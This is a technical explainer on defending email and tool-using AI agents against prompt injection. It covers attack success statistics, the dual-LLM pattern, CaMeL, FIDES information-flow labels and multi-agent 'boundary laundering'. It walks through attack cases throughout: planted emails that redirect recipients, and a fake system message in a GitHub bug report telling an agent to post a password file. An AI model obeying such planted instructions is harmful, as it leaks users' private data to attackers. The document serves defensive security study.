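At Fable 5.1's failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that receives one attack a day for a year has about a 31% chance ($1-0.999^{365}$) of obeying at least one. At GPT-6 Sol's indirect failure rate of 2.87%, the chance passes 50% after 24 attacks.

Measured results can differ greatly from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates after one, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat gives similar figures for Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, without safeguards. The last row starts from the rate for untuned emails against Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant.

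| Model | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | up to 45 | up to 26% | 96.7% |

The formula overestimates the risk for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If five of 100 agents always obey a certain email and the other 95 never do, the average success rate stays at 5% however often the attacker sends that email.

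It is far too optimistic for Sonnet 4.6, because in that case the attacker learned from each failure. Later emails were much more likely to work than the first, so the first email's success rate was a poor predictor of the outcome.

### An agent that reads mail from strangers

An operator also needs to know how many attacks will arrive, which no benchmark can measure. If an agent reads 50,000 emails from strangers in a year and one in 1,000 contains an attack, it will face 50 attacks. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% if each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, but about 77% if each has a 2.87% chance. If one email in 100 contains an attack, the agent will face 500 attacks, and even a 0.1% success rate gives a 39% chance that at least one succeeds.

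Published rates are still useful for choosing between models that the same attackers have tested under the same conditions. They can also show that one way of working is riskier than another, as Gray Swan's benchmark does for screen control and tool use. But they cannot give the chance of a breach at a particular company, where the attacker may have spent a week perfecting one email for that company's agent.

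A success rate also doesn't measure the damage. An attack that makes the agent reveal one meeting time counts the same as one that makes it forward the whole mailbox, if both achieve the attacker's goal. The operator has more control over the damage than over whether an attack succeeds. An agent that can read only the messages about one order, and reply only to the customer who placed it, can leak much less when an attack succeeds.

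## What is gained by separating planning from reading?

Another way to limit the damage is to split the agent's work between two models. The first reads the attacker's email but has no tools, while the second uses the tools and never receives the email. An attacker who manipulates the first model can change the text it returns but cannot make it send anything.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed splitting planning and reading between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planning model, which he called privileged, receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The reading model, which he called quarantined, processes untrusted text. A third component, the controller, is an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores each result under a name such as VAR1. VAR1 is a hidden variable, meaning that the planning model can ask the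 controller to pass it to a tool or to the reading model but never sees its contents.

The Project X request to summarise recent emails and send the summary to the manager would run like this:

1. The planning model requests an email search for "Project X", with the result to go into VAR1.
2. The controller runs the search, stores the emails and reports only that VAR1 is ready.
3. The planning model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the emails to the reading model and stores its answer as VAR2.
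4. The planning model requests an email to the manager with VAR2 as the body. The controller inserts the summary and sends the message.

Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. The reading model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending email. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it requests the same four steps as before. Neither model has to recognise the attack, so the protection also works against new attacks.

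The summary itself is less safe. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides how the reading model answers and the answer can depend on anything in the query, including private data. The manager might therefore receive a false summary, or one that repeats a salary figure from another email in the search results.

Willison lets the reading model's answer go back to the planning model only when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". The controller can check that the answer is in the set, so a planted instruction can't get through to the planning model.

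Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model would undo the protection. An attacker can also trick the user. A planted email could put instructions in the summary for the user to paste an encoded string into a website, and the string could contain the user's own data.

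### The altered recipient

The split protects the choice of tools, but an attacker can still change the values that the tools receive. Suppose the user wants the summary to go to the new project lead, whose address is in one of the emails. The planning model cannot read the address, so it has the reading model find it and then requests an email to the address returned. If the attacker has planted a different address for the project lead in an email, the reading model may return that one. The agent then sends the summary to the attacker, even though it follows the steps the user wanted.

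Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere identified this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the 2025 paper that introduced a system called CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the document. Willison (2025) accepts this as a flaw in his design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

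*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that the planning model alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the values in those calls. Separating planning from reading provides only control-flow integrity.

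Separating planning from reading should stop many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attacker who wants a payment fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. About two thirds of the attacks should therefore fail even if no one checks any values.

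In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains a call that the attacker could misuse. The proportion of such pairs is probably higher for an agent whose job is to send email, because almost every plan it makes includes a sending step.

### How CaMeL checks each value

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The planning model writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs, using only the user's request and trusted information such as the tool descriptions. For Project X, if the user gave the manager's address in the request, the program might look like this:

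```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(recipient="manager@example.com", body=summary)
```

The programming language is a restricted version of Python. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), it leaves out recursive functions and any functions the planning model defines itself. A custom interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program and tracks which values contributed to which others.

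*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tags, called capabilities, that the interpreter attaches to every function's output. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. A value that the program computes from others inherits their tags, so `summary` counts as untrusted because `emails` does.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function. The policy receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason. The interpreter therefore acts as a reference monitor, but it has information that a monitor checking only the finished email would lack.

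A policy might require the user's approval for an email unless the recipient's address is trusted. In the program above, the address came from the user, so the interpreter sends the message without asking. The summary is untrusted, but the policy accepts untrusted text in the body.

If the project lead's address is in the emails, the planning model has to write the last step differently:

```
address = reading_model("Find the project lead's address", emails)
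send_email(recipient=address, body=summary)
```

Here `address` comes from emails that a stranger could have written, so the interpreter refuses to send the message or asks the user to approve it. It does this even if the address is genuine, because it checks where the address came from rather than trying to detect an attack. Willison suggests that a policy could also accept addresses the user already knows and trusts, which would mean fewer unnecessary questions.

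The Readers tag handles cases where a legitimate recipient would receive content they shouldn't see. If only the user and the payroll office may read an employee's home address, a policy, unlike a content scanner, can allow an email containing it to go to payroll and block the same text from going to a supplier.

The design may also improve privacy. The CaMeL paper points out that extracting facts from an email is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller reading model could do it, perhaps on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then see the user's request but none of the emails.

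### Errors in the tracking

These checks depend on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. In one, the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into a longer text. If a plan takes a name from an email and adds "@example.com", the resulting recipient could therefore pass the check even if an attacker chose the name.

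CaMeL's interpreter also mishandles conditions. Suppose a program sets the variable `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks `rich` as secret. The program can then send an email only if `rich` is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues also describe a leak through CaMeL's retries after a refusal.

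An attacker cannot write the program, so they can exploit the first two errors only if the planning model happens to produce suitable code. That makes the errors less alarming in practice, but because of them the existing interpreter cannot guarantee the protection the design is meant to provide. The CaMeL paper does not prove that the system's tracking is sound, and calls formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues have since built a different interpreter with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it.

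### The original results

In a passage quoted by Willison, CaMeL's creators wrote that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, from the funder Schmidt Sciences, goes further and states that CaMeL fended off all known prompt injection attacks.

That is an exaggeration, since the original evaluation recorded two successful attacks, as Garby and colleagues report. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's creators regard this as outside their threat model because the agent did what the user asked, though the user would still lose the money. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

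Almost all of AgentDojo's attacks seem to fail against CaMeL, but CaMeL can also greatly reduce utility. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports an adapted re-run in which no attack succeeded in 629 attacked runs, but only 29 of 97 tasks were completed without an attack.

### Which tasks can a fixed plan serve?

A plan written in advance works when the user's request already determines the steps. The Project X agent has to search, summarise and send, whatever the emails contain, so the same plan would work for three emails or 300.

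The plan can also include conditions. If the user asks the agent to warn a customer when the supplier reports a delay, the program can use the reading model to check for a delay and send the warning only if there is one. An attacker could cause a false warning by faking a report from the supplier. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose between steps the planning model has already written, but cannot add a new one, such as sending the customer's file to a stranger.

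The planning model writes its program without access to the tools' output, so it needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. An ordinary agent can read a search result and work out which part is the sender's name. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of the output format to every tool in their tests to get reasonable utility. A developer only has to write this description once for each tool.

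Better documentation does not help with a data-dependent task, where the agent cannot know the next step until it has read something. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email about a team event. The email contains an invoice and several requests, and the user tells the agent to "take care of what it asks for". A fixed plan would stop an attacker who planted a line in the email from changing the caterer's bank details or obtaining the guest list. But it would leave the job unfinished, because the requests appear only in the email.

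Such tasks are common in office work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that an agent may discover that it needs another file or tool only after looking at its first results. AgentDojo's tasks are more predictable. The CaMeL plans that Foerster and colleagues examined in AgentDojo were mostly linear and averaged about five tool calls. AgentDojo results therefore probably overstate how useful fixed plans would be to someone who gives an agent a whole inbox.

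Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's unfinished tasks to this problem. In some runs, the agent also continued with the wrong data. A tool that could not find records for the exact machine or dates requested returned records for something similar, and the program carried on because it had no step to check for a substitution. An email agent could make the same mistake by summarising last month's messages when a search for this month's finds none.

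If the planning model tries to avoid the problem by preparing for every possible instruction, it can give whoever wrote the instructions control of the agent again. Garby and colleagues saw this happen when they ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that went through the file and could call any tool an instruction required. Attacks that a fixed plan should have made impossible succeeded in two of 340 completed runs, both on this task.

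A safer option is to involve the user between two plans. The agent could summarise the caterer's email, and the user could then request a specific payment, which would get its own plan. This suits an occasional invoice but would defeat the purpose of an agent that answers 200 emails a day. The user would also have to notice if the summary contained a false bank account.

### The work of writing policies

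Someone has to write a CaMeL policy for each tool that sends or changes something, and a labelling rule for each tool that fetches data, because CaMeL cannot determine who should receive an email without them. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 policies and 46 labelling rules for the simulated accounts in AgentDojo.

The labelling rules can be complicated. The permitted readers of a calendar event might be the user and everyone invited to it. The event's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but not if it came from someone else's invitation. Applying these rules means looking up the guests and the author each time the agent fetches an event. A company that connects the agent to its customer database or billing system would have to make similar decisions about every type of record.

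The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and warns that frequent requests for approval will tire them. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the system that controls access to Amazon's cloud services.

Strict policies also block legitimate work. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the tasks without policies and 37.5% with policies. The margins of error are wide because there are only 16 different tasks, but a second model showed a similar drop. Some requests, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, require the agent to act on untrusted data, so a policy that always forbids this blocks them.

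Each CaMeL policy checks one tool call just before it runs, so rules that span several steps, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network", are awkward to express. The fixed plan helps here because a program can examine all of it before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, maps every path the plan could take and checks each one against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of the problem and can try again.

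In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose mostly rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result is better evidence of what the extra check can do than of how often CaMeL would fail. CaMeLoT leaves some checks to CaMeL because the facts they depend on, such as who can read a shared file, may change between planning and sending.

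### When one agent gives instructions to another

Many products divide a task among several agents, with one in charge. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL inside each agent does not protect the whole system. In their example, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third could send Slack messages and emails. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

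The first two agents handled the planted text correctly, as a value that their planning models never received. But the coordinating agent then sent the third agent a message that said "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The third agent treated the entire message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

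Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which goes to the receiving agent's planning model, and any data from tools, which travels separately as hidden variables. The interpreter enforces the separation by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also passes on each value's capabilities, so a policy in the third agent can still depend on the database the summary came from.

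This was tested with five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacked runs per model. None of the agents had policies, so the test measured only the effect of separating planning from reading. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering.

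The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, and these were fixed attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted every time without any defence. The stronger reason to use multi-CaMeL is that an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the Slack example shows. Once CaMeL is in place, closing the gap also lowers task completion only slightly. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, these reductions were 13.4 points and less than one point.

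## How can labels decide what may be sent, and to whom?

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any email, so CaMeL cannot finish a job whose steps appear only in an email. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, lets the planning model choose one step at a time and, where necessary, use what the agent has read. Because a planted instruction could then influence the choice, FIDES labels all the data the agent handles, and a reference monitor checks the labels before each tool call.

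Security engineers call this information-flow control, which is much older than AI agents. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a related defence, traces the two halves of this approach to classic models of computer security. Bell and LaPadula's model keeps secrets from anyone without permission to have them, and Biba's keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable data. An email agent needs both because an attacker steals data by influencing the agent and then receiving what it sends.

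### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a piece of data. FIDES uses two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's request is trusted and an email from a stranger is untrusted. Anything the agent writes from both is untrusted too, because the stranger could have influenced it.

A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The simplest version has two values, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high). Two values are too few for an agent that sends email because, for example, an employee's home address is secret but the payroll office needs it. FIDES can therefore use a list of permitted readers as the label.

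Suppose A, B and C may read a budget, while B, C and D may read a schedule. If an agent summarises both documents, it may send the summary only to B and C, because A has no right to the schedule and D has no right to the budget. The operation that combines two labels is the join, written $\sqcup$. For reader lists $S_1$ and $S_2$ it keeps only the people on both, here B and C:

$$S_1 \sqcup S_2 = S_1 \cap S_2$$

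For integrity, $T \sqcup U = U$. In both cases, the join is the least restrictive label that preserves the restrictions on both inputs.

The labels also have an order, written $\sqsubseteq$. The statement $x \sqsubseteq y$ means that $y$ is at least as restrictive as $x$, so data labelled $x$ may flow to a place labelled $y$. Thus $T \sqsubseteq U$ and $L \sqsubseteq H$. With reader lists the symbol is easy to misread, because it looks like the sign for "is a subset of" but runs the opposite way. Removing a reader makes a label more restrictive, so $\{A,B,C\} \sqsubseteq \{B,C\}$ even though $\{B,C\}$ is the smaller set. In general,

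$$S \sqsubseteq R \quad\text{means}\quad R \subseteq S.$$

Costa and colleagues write the condition for sending a message as $S \sqsubseteq R$, where $S$ is the list of people who may read the content and $R$ is the list of recipients. This means that every recipient must be a permitted reader, or $R \subseteq S$ in set notation. A program that checked $S \subseteq R$ instead would let an attacker receive the message as long as every permitted reader also received it.

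Reader lists can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to reply to the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but is not yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which leaves only Alex, so the agent cannot send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

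The tools attach the labels when they fetch data. An email tool can take the list of permitted readers from the sender and recipient fields. This list may be too short, since someone could have shared the email more widely, but that mistake blocks harmless messages rather than leaking private ones.

### How labels move through the agent loop

In the simplest version of the design, the program keeps one label for the whole conversation, the context label. It has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. For the Project X request to summarise recent emails and send the summary to the manager, the labels change like this:

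1. The user's request opens the conversation. By default it is trusted and public.
2. The program sends the conversation to the model, which requests an email search. The request inherits the context label, so it is trusted.
3. The program checks the request against the policy for the search tool and runs it.
4. The program labels the search results with the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and the emails. Some emails came from a supplier, so the results are untrusted. Only the user may read all of them.
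5. The program adds the results to the conversation and joins their label to the context label, which is now untrusted and readable only by the user.
6. The model requests an email to the manager. This request inherits the new context label, and the program checks it against the policy for the email tool.

The model's output gets the label of everything in its input because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input affected the output. Under this cautious rule, one untrusted email makes every later request untrusted. Engineers call a label that spreads this way taint. Costa and colleagues mention methods for estimating which messages influenced an answer, but FIDES does not use them.

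Data that a tool writes also gets a label. If the agent saves the emails to a file and reads the file later, the restrictions still apply. A failed check ends the run in the formal version of the loop, but in the tests the agent received a message that the call had been blocked, so it could try something else.

### Two rules for outgoing calls

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives short names to the two rules that FIDES enforces. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make it nor any argument that matters. The permitted-flow rule allows a call only if every recipient may read the data in it.

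The trusted-action rule on its own stops a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it does not stop the agent from mistakenly sending a private file to the wrong colleague, because that mistake involves no untrusted data.

With only the permitted-flow rule, planted text can still make the agent send an email, but it cannot make the agent reveal information to anyone not allowed to see it. For example, an attacker could make the agent send the manager a false deadline, but could not obtain the project's budget.

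Enforcing both rules gives the strongest protection, but it would often stop an outgoing agent from doing its job. The user asked the agent to send the manager a summary of the supplier's emails, but the permitted-flow rule forbids this because she was not a recipient of those emails. People often send emails to share information that the recipient could not already read, and the user has the authority to decide to do so. Deliberately releasing confidential data to new readers is called declassification.

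If the program enforces the trusted-action rule but not the permitted-flow rule, the user can declassify data and an attacker cannot, which security researchers call robust declassification. For tools that send data out, FIDES can be slightly more permissive and allow any call that satisfies at least one of the two rules, so an agent that has read a stranger's email can still write to people who are allowed to read everything in its message.

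| Did untrusted data influence the decision? | May every recipient read the content? | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | At least one rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| No | No | Allow | Block | Allow | Block |
| Yes | Yes | Block | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Yes | No | Block | Block | Block | Block |

A system can require each message to meet at least one of two rules: untrusted text did not influence the decision to send it, or the recipient has a right to its content. This blocks only messages that break both rules, which is the combination an attacker needs to steal data.

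The same rules work for web requests if the program treats a website as a place anyone can read. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a page is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential data. A fixed list of approved sites always allows or always blocks a given site, whereas labels let the decision depend on what the agent has read. Flowsh extends FIDES's approach to agents that run command-line programs. It tracks which files each command opens and stores the labels with the files.

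The rules still do not let the simple agent finish the Project X task. By the time it asks to email the manager, it has read the supplier's messages, so its decision to send the email is untrusted, and the manager is not allowed to read the content. The program blocks the email even if every message in the mailbox is genuine.

### Hidden variables

FIDES also solves this problem with hidden variables, but it hides less than CaMeL does. When a tool returns data, the program compares each part's label with the context label. If adding a part would make the context label more restrictive, the program hides that part in a variable. The planning model can read everything else. In a list of emails, for instance, it might see the dates but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies.

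The context label therefore stays trusted. When the planning model passes a hidden variable to a tool, the program inserts the variable's contents with their own label. An email can then have an untrusted body even though its recipient and the decision to send it are trusted, and the policy can set different rules for each.

Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the one in FIDES can also read a hidden variable. This makes some data-dependent tasks possible, but the contents then taint the context, so the rules may block later tool calls. How much this limits the agent depends on what it still has to do.

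### Answers of a fixed type

The planning model often needs only one fact from an email. FIDES lets it ask a reading model a question and specify the form of the answer, such as true or false. The program that runs the reading model can enforce this form with constrained decoding, which blocks any text that would break the required format as the model generates its answer. An attacker who completely controls the reading model can then choose whether it answers "true" or "false", but cannot make it output anything else.

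Costa and colleagues include the answer's type in its label. The types are also ordered by how much information each can carry, from a yes-or-no answer through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email is still untrusted, but the policy can accept it because its label shows that it is only a yes or no. Accepting untrusted data for a particular use is called endorsement.

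An answer limited to "true" or "false" cannot contain an instruction such as "send the mailbox to this address", which the planning model might obey if it appeared in a free-text answer. As with the choice among known web addresses, an attacker who controls which of $n$ fixed answers is picked gets at most $\log_2 n$ bits of influence, or one bit for a yes-or-no question.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea into working agents. One arranges meetings by email. Its reading model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots chosen from a fixed set, and its planning model compares these with the user's calendar. Against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, a planted request for the calendar's contents succeeded in 63% of email threads. Against the protected agent, it succeeded in none.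 Utility was 90% for the ordinary agent and 91% for the protected one.

The method did much worse on a task where the details were harder to fit into fixed fields. An agent that fixes software bugs had to work from categories, file numbers and line numbers instead of the written bug report. With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but utility also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Developers can probably expect results like the calendar agent's if their agent handles appointments or order numbers, and results like the bug fixer's if it handles customer complaints.

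A typed answer can also be false, so an attacker can still influence which of the available steps the agent takes, as in a CaMeL plan with conditions. This influence grows with the number of questions, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. *Trident* limits it by giving each task a budget in bits, which the administrator sets before the task starts. Asking whether an email contains an invoice uses one bit, and asking which of three known suppliers sent it uses $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58.

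Small answers are riskier when the data is private, because a single bit can reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets a small value through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was a harmless exception or a leak. Typed answers are therefore better for choosing the agent's next step than for deciding what to tell outsiders.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues work through three tasks to show what each part of the design adds. They use an informal version of the trusted-action rule, under which a call is safe if the model based it only on trusted inputs.

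In the simplest task, the agent has to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack. An ordinary agent breaks the rule because the emails are in its context when it requests the Slack message. With hidden variables, the planning model passes the emails to the Slack tool by variable name, without seeing their contents. The user's request alone determined both steps, so the message can be sent.

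If the user wants a summary instead, hidden variables are not enough because some model has to read the emails. Reading them would taint the planning model's context, so the planning model asks the reading model for a summary. The summary comes back as another hidden variable, which the planning model passes to Slack. The Project X request works the same way. A policy could rule out a manipulated summary by also requiring the message body to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

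The hardest task is data-dependent. The agent has to check whether any of the three emails asks for a meeting and, if so, add it to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the program stores their text in a hidden variable.
2. The planning model asks the reading model whether there is a meeting request and allows only a yes-or-no answer.
3. The planning model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
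5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule, because an untrusted answer influenced the decision to create the event. A policy that accepts a yes-or-no answer lets the task finish. The attacker can cause a false meeting to appear and supply its details, including the participants. If the calendar tool emails invitations, its policy should therefore check the participants separately.

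### The 2025 tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Most runs used GPT-4o, and some used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably follow fewer planted instructions and make better use of hidden variables.

The attacker in the tests knew the agent's tools and planted instructions to call them. AgentDojo counted 160 successful attacks against an ordinary agent with no rules. Costa and colleagues checked these by hand and judged 152 to be real. FIDES without its rules allowed 21, because the planning model could still open a hidden variable and follow the instructions in it. With the rules on, no real attack succeeded against either agent.

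Costa and colleagues did not count every attack as "real". They excluded calls that AgentDojo had counted even though the rules blocked them, which were plainly not successes. They also excluded attacks that only changed the agent's text, such as one that made it praise a particular hotel, and actions the rules permit, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. Neither of these last two kinds leaks private data, though a user could still object to them.

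The labels also made the test easier than a real deployment. Costa and colleagues gave an untrusted label to every field that at least one AgentDojo attack used. A company would have to work out, without a list of the attacks, which fields an attacker could reach. The zero is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right.

The rule for the email tool was also weaker than it could have been. It allowed an email if the decision to send was trusted, or if the recipients were permitted readers and the message contained no untrusted link. It did not check the integrity labels of the arguments, so an attacker who had planted a false address for the new project lead could still receive the summary. FIDES can require a trusted recipient, and an operator whose agent handles confidential mail should turn on that requirement.

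The table gives utility without an attack, as a percentage of tasks completed. The means weight the four suites equally.

| Model | Agent | Rules | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
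| GPT-4o | FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | Ordinary | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1 | Ordinary | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1 | FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1 | FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes more tasks than the ordinary agent when both run with the rules on, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. That comparison shows the value of hidden variables. An operator deciding whether to adopt FIDES would instead compare it with an agent that has no rules. FIDES completes fewer tasks than that agent, by about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. These runs had no user to approve blocked calls, an option that Kolluri and colleagues tested later.

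Much of the loss in banking and Slack is deliberate. More than 40% of the tasks in each are data-dependent, compared with 5% in the workspace suite and 10% in travel. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the rules block the payment once the agent has read the file. GPT-4o caused other failures itself, for example by confusing variable names. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels it did not need, which tainted the context.

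The exception is travel, where the ordinary agent with rules beat FIDES. The rules let many travel tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks, so hiding the text brought little benefit and made the work harder. With the stronger model, the gap narrowed from 32 points to 7.

The tests did not use constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the figures do not measure how much typed answers would help. Luck also affected the figures. In one banking task, GPT-4o had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It picked one because the amount was large, without reading the hidden descriptions, and the task counted as complete.

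### The release in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced it on 20 May with the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, the software-hosting site. In the example, an attacker files a public report that ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment.

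Suppose the model obeys the fake message. The program has already labelled the report as untrusted, and when the agent reads the password file, the context becomes private too. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the program blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it. This protects the passwords even though the attack fooled the model. By default, the framework also hides untrusted results from the planning model, so that model would never have received the fake message.

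Developers can set whether each tool may run in an untrusted context and the most confidential data it may handle. The framework has three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which includes personal details and login credentials. These levels suit a comment tool, because anyone can read a public comment, but not an email tool, which may send private data to the manager but not to a stranger. Setting the email tool's limit to public would stop it from sending private data to either person, and setting it to private would let it send the data to both, unless the integrity check stopped the email to the stranger.

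Reader lists would solve this, and Microsoft has published an experimental gateway that supports them. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Its example policy for Teams allows a message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, the gateway looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it asks the user whether to send the message and names the people who would gain access. For each tool, a developer has to describe its output, write a function that labels its results, and choose or write a policy.

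In the released version, the framework treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public, according to Microsoft's documentation. The documentation calls this secure by default, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a mailbox tool, the framework will treat private emails as safe to send to anyone. An operator can change the default to private.

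Developers can also turn enforcement off while the framework keeps tracking labels, which helps them find labelling mistakes before the rules block real work. The most common complaint may be that the rules block too much, because without hidden variables a single untrusted bug report leaves the agent's context untrusted for the rest of the run unless the developer removes the report.

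## What can an agent still do after reading untrusted data?

An agent that tracks labels can lose access to its email tool by reading one web page. Suppose a user writes: "Check whether Friday is a public holiday in Poland. Email my manager that the Project X review is at ten, send the supplier our delivery address and remind the team to bring their passes." The agent has one context label, and the program lets it send email only while that label is trusted.

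| Call | Context label before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for Polish public holidays | Trusted | The search runs, and its result makes the context untrusted |
| Email the manager | Untrusted | The program refuses |
| Email the supplier | Untrusted | The program refuses |
| Email the team | Untrusted | The program refuses |

The web page is a calendar with no malicious content, and everything in the three emails comes from the user. The program still blocks the emails because it cannot determine whether the page influenced them. Security researchers call this label creep. As an agent works, its labels become so restrictive that they block harmless actions.

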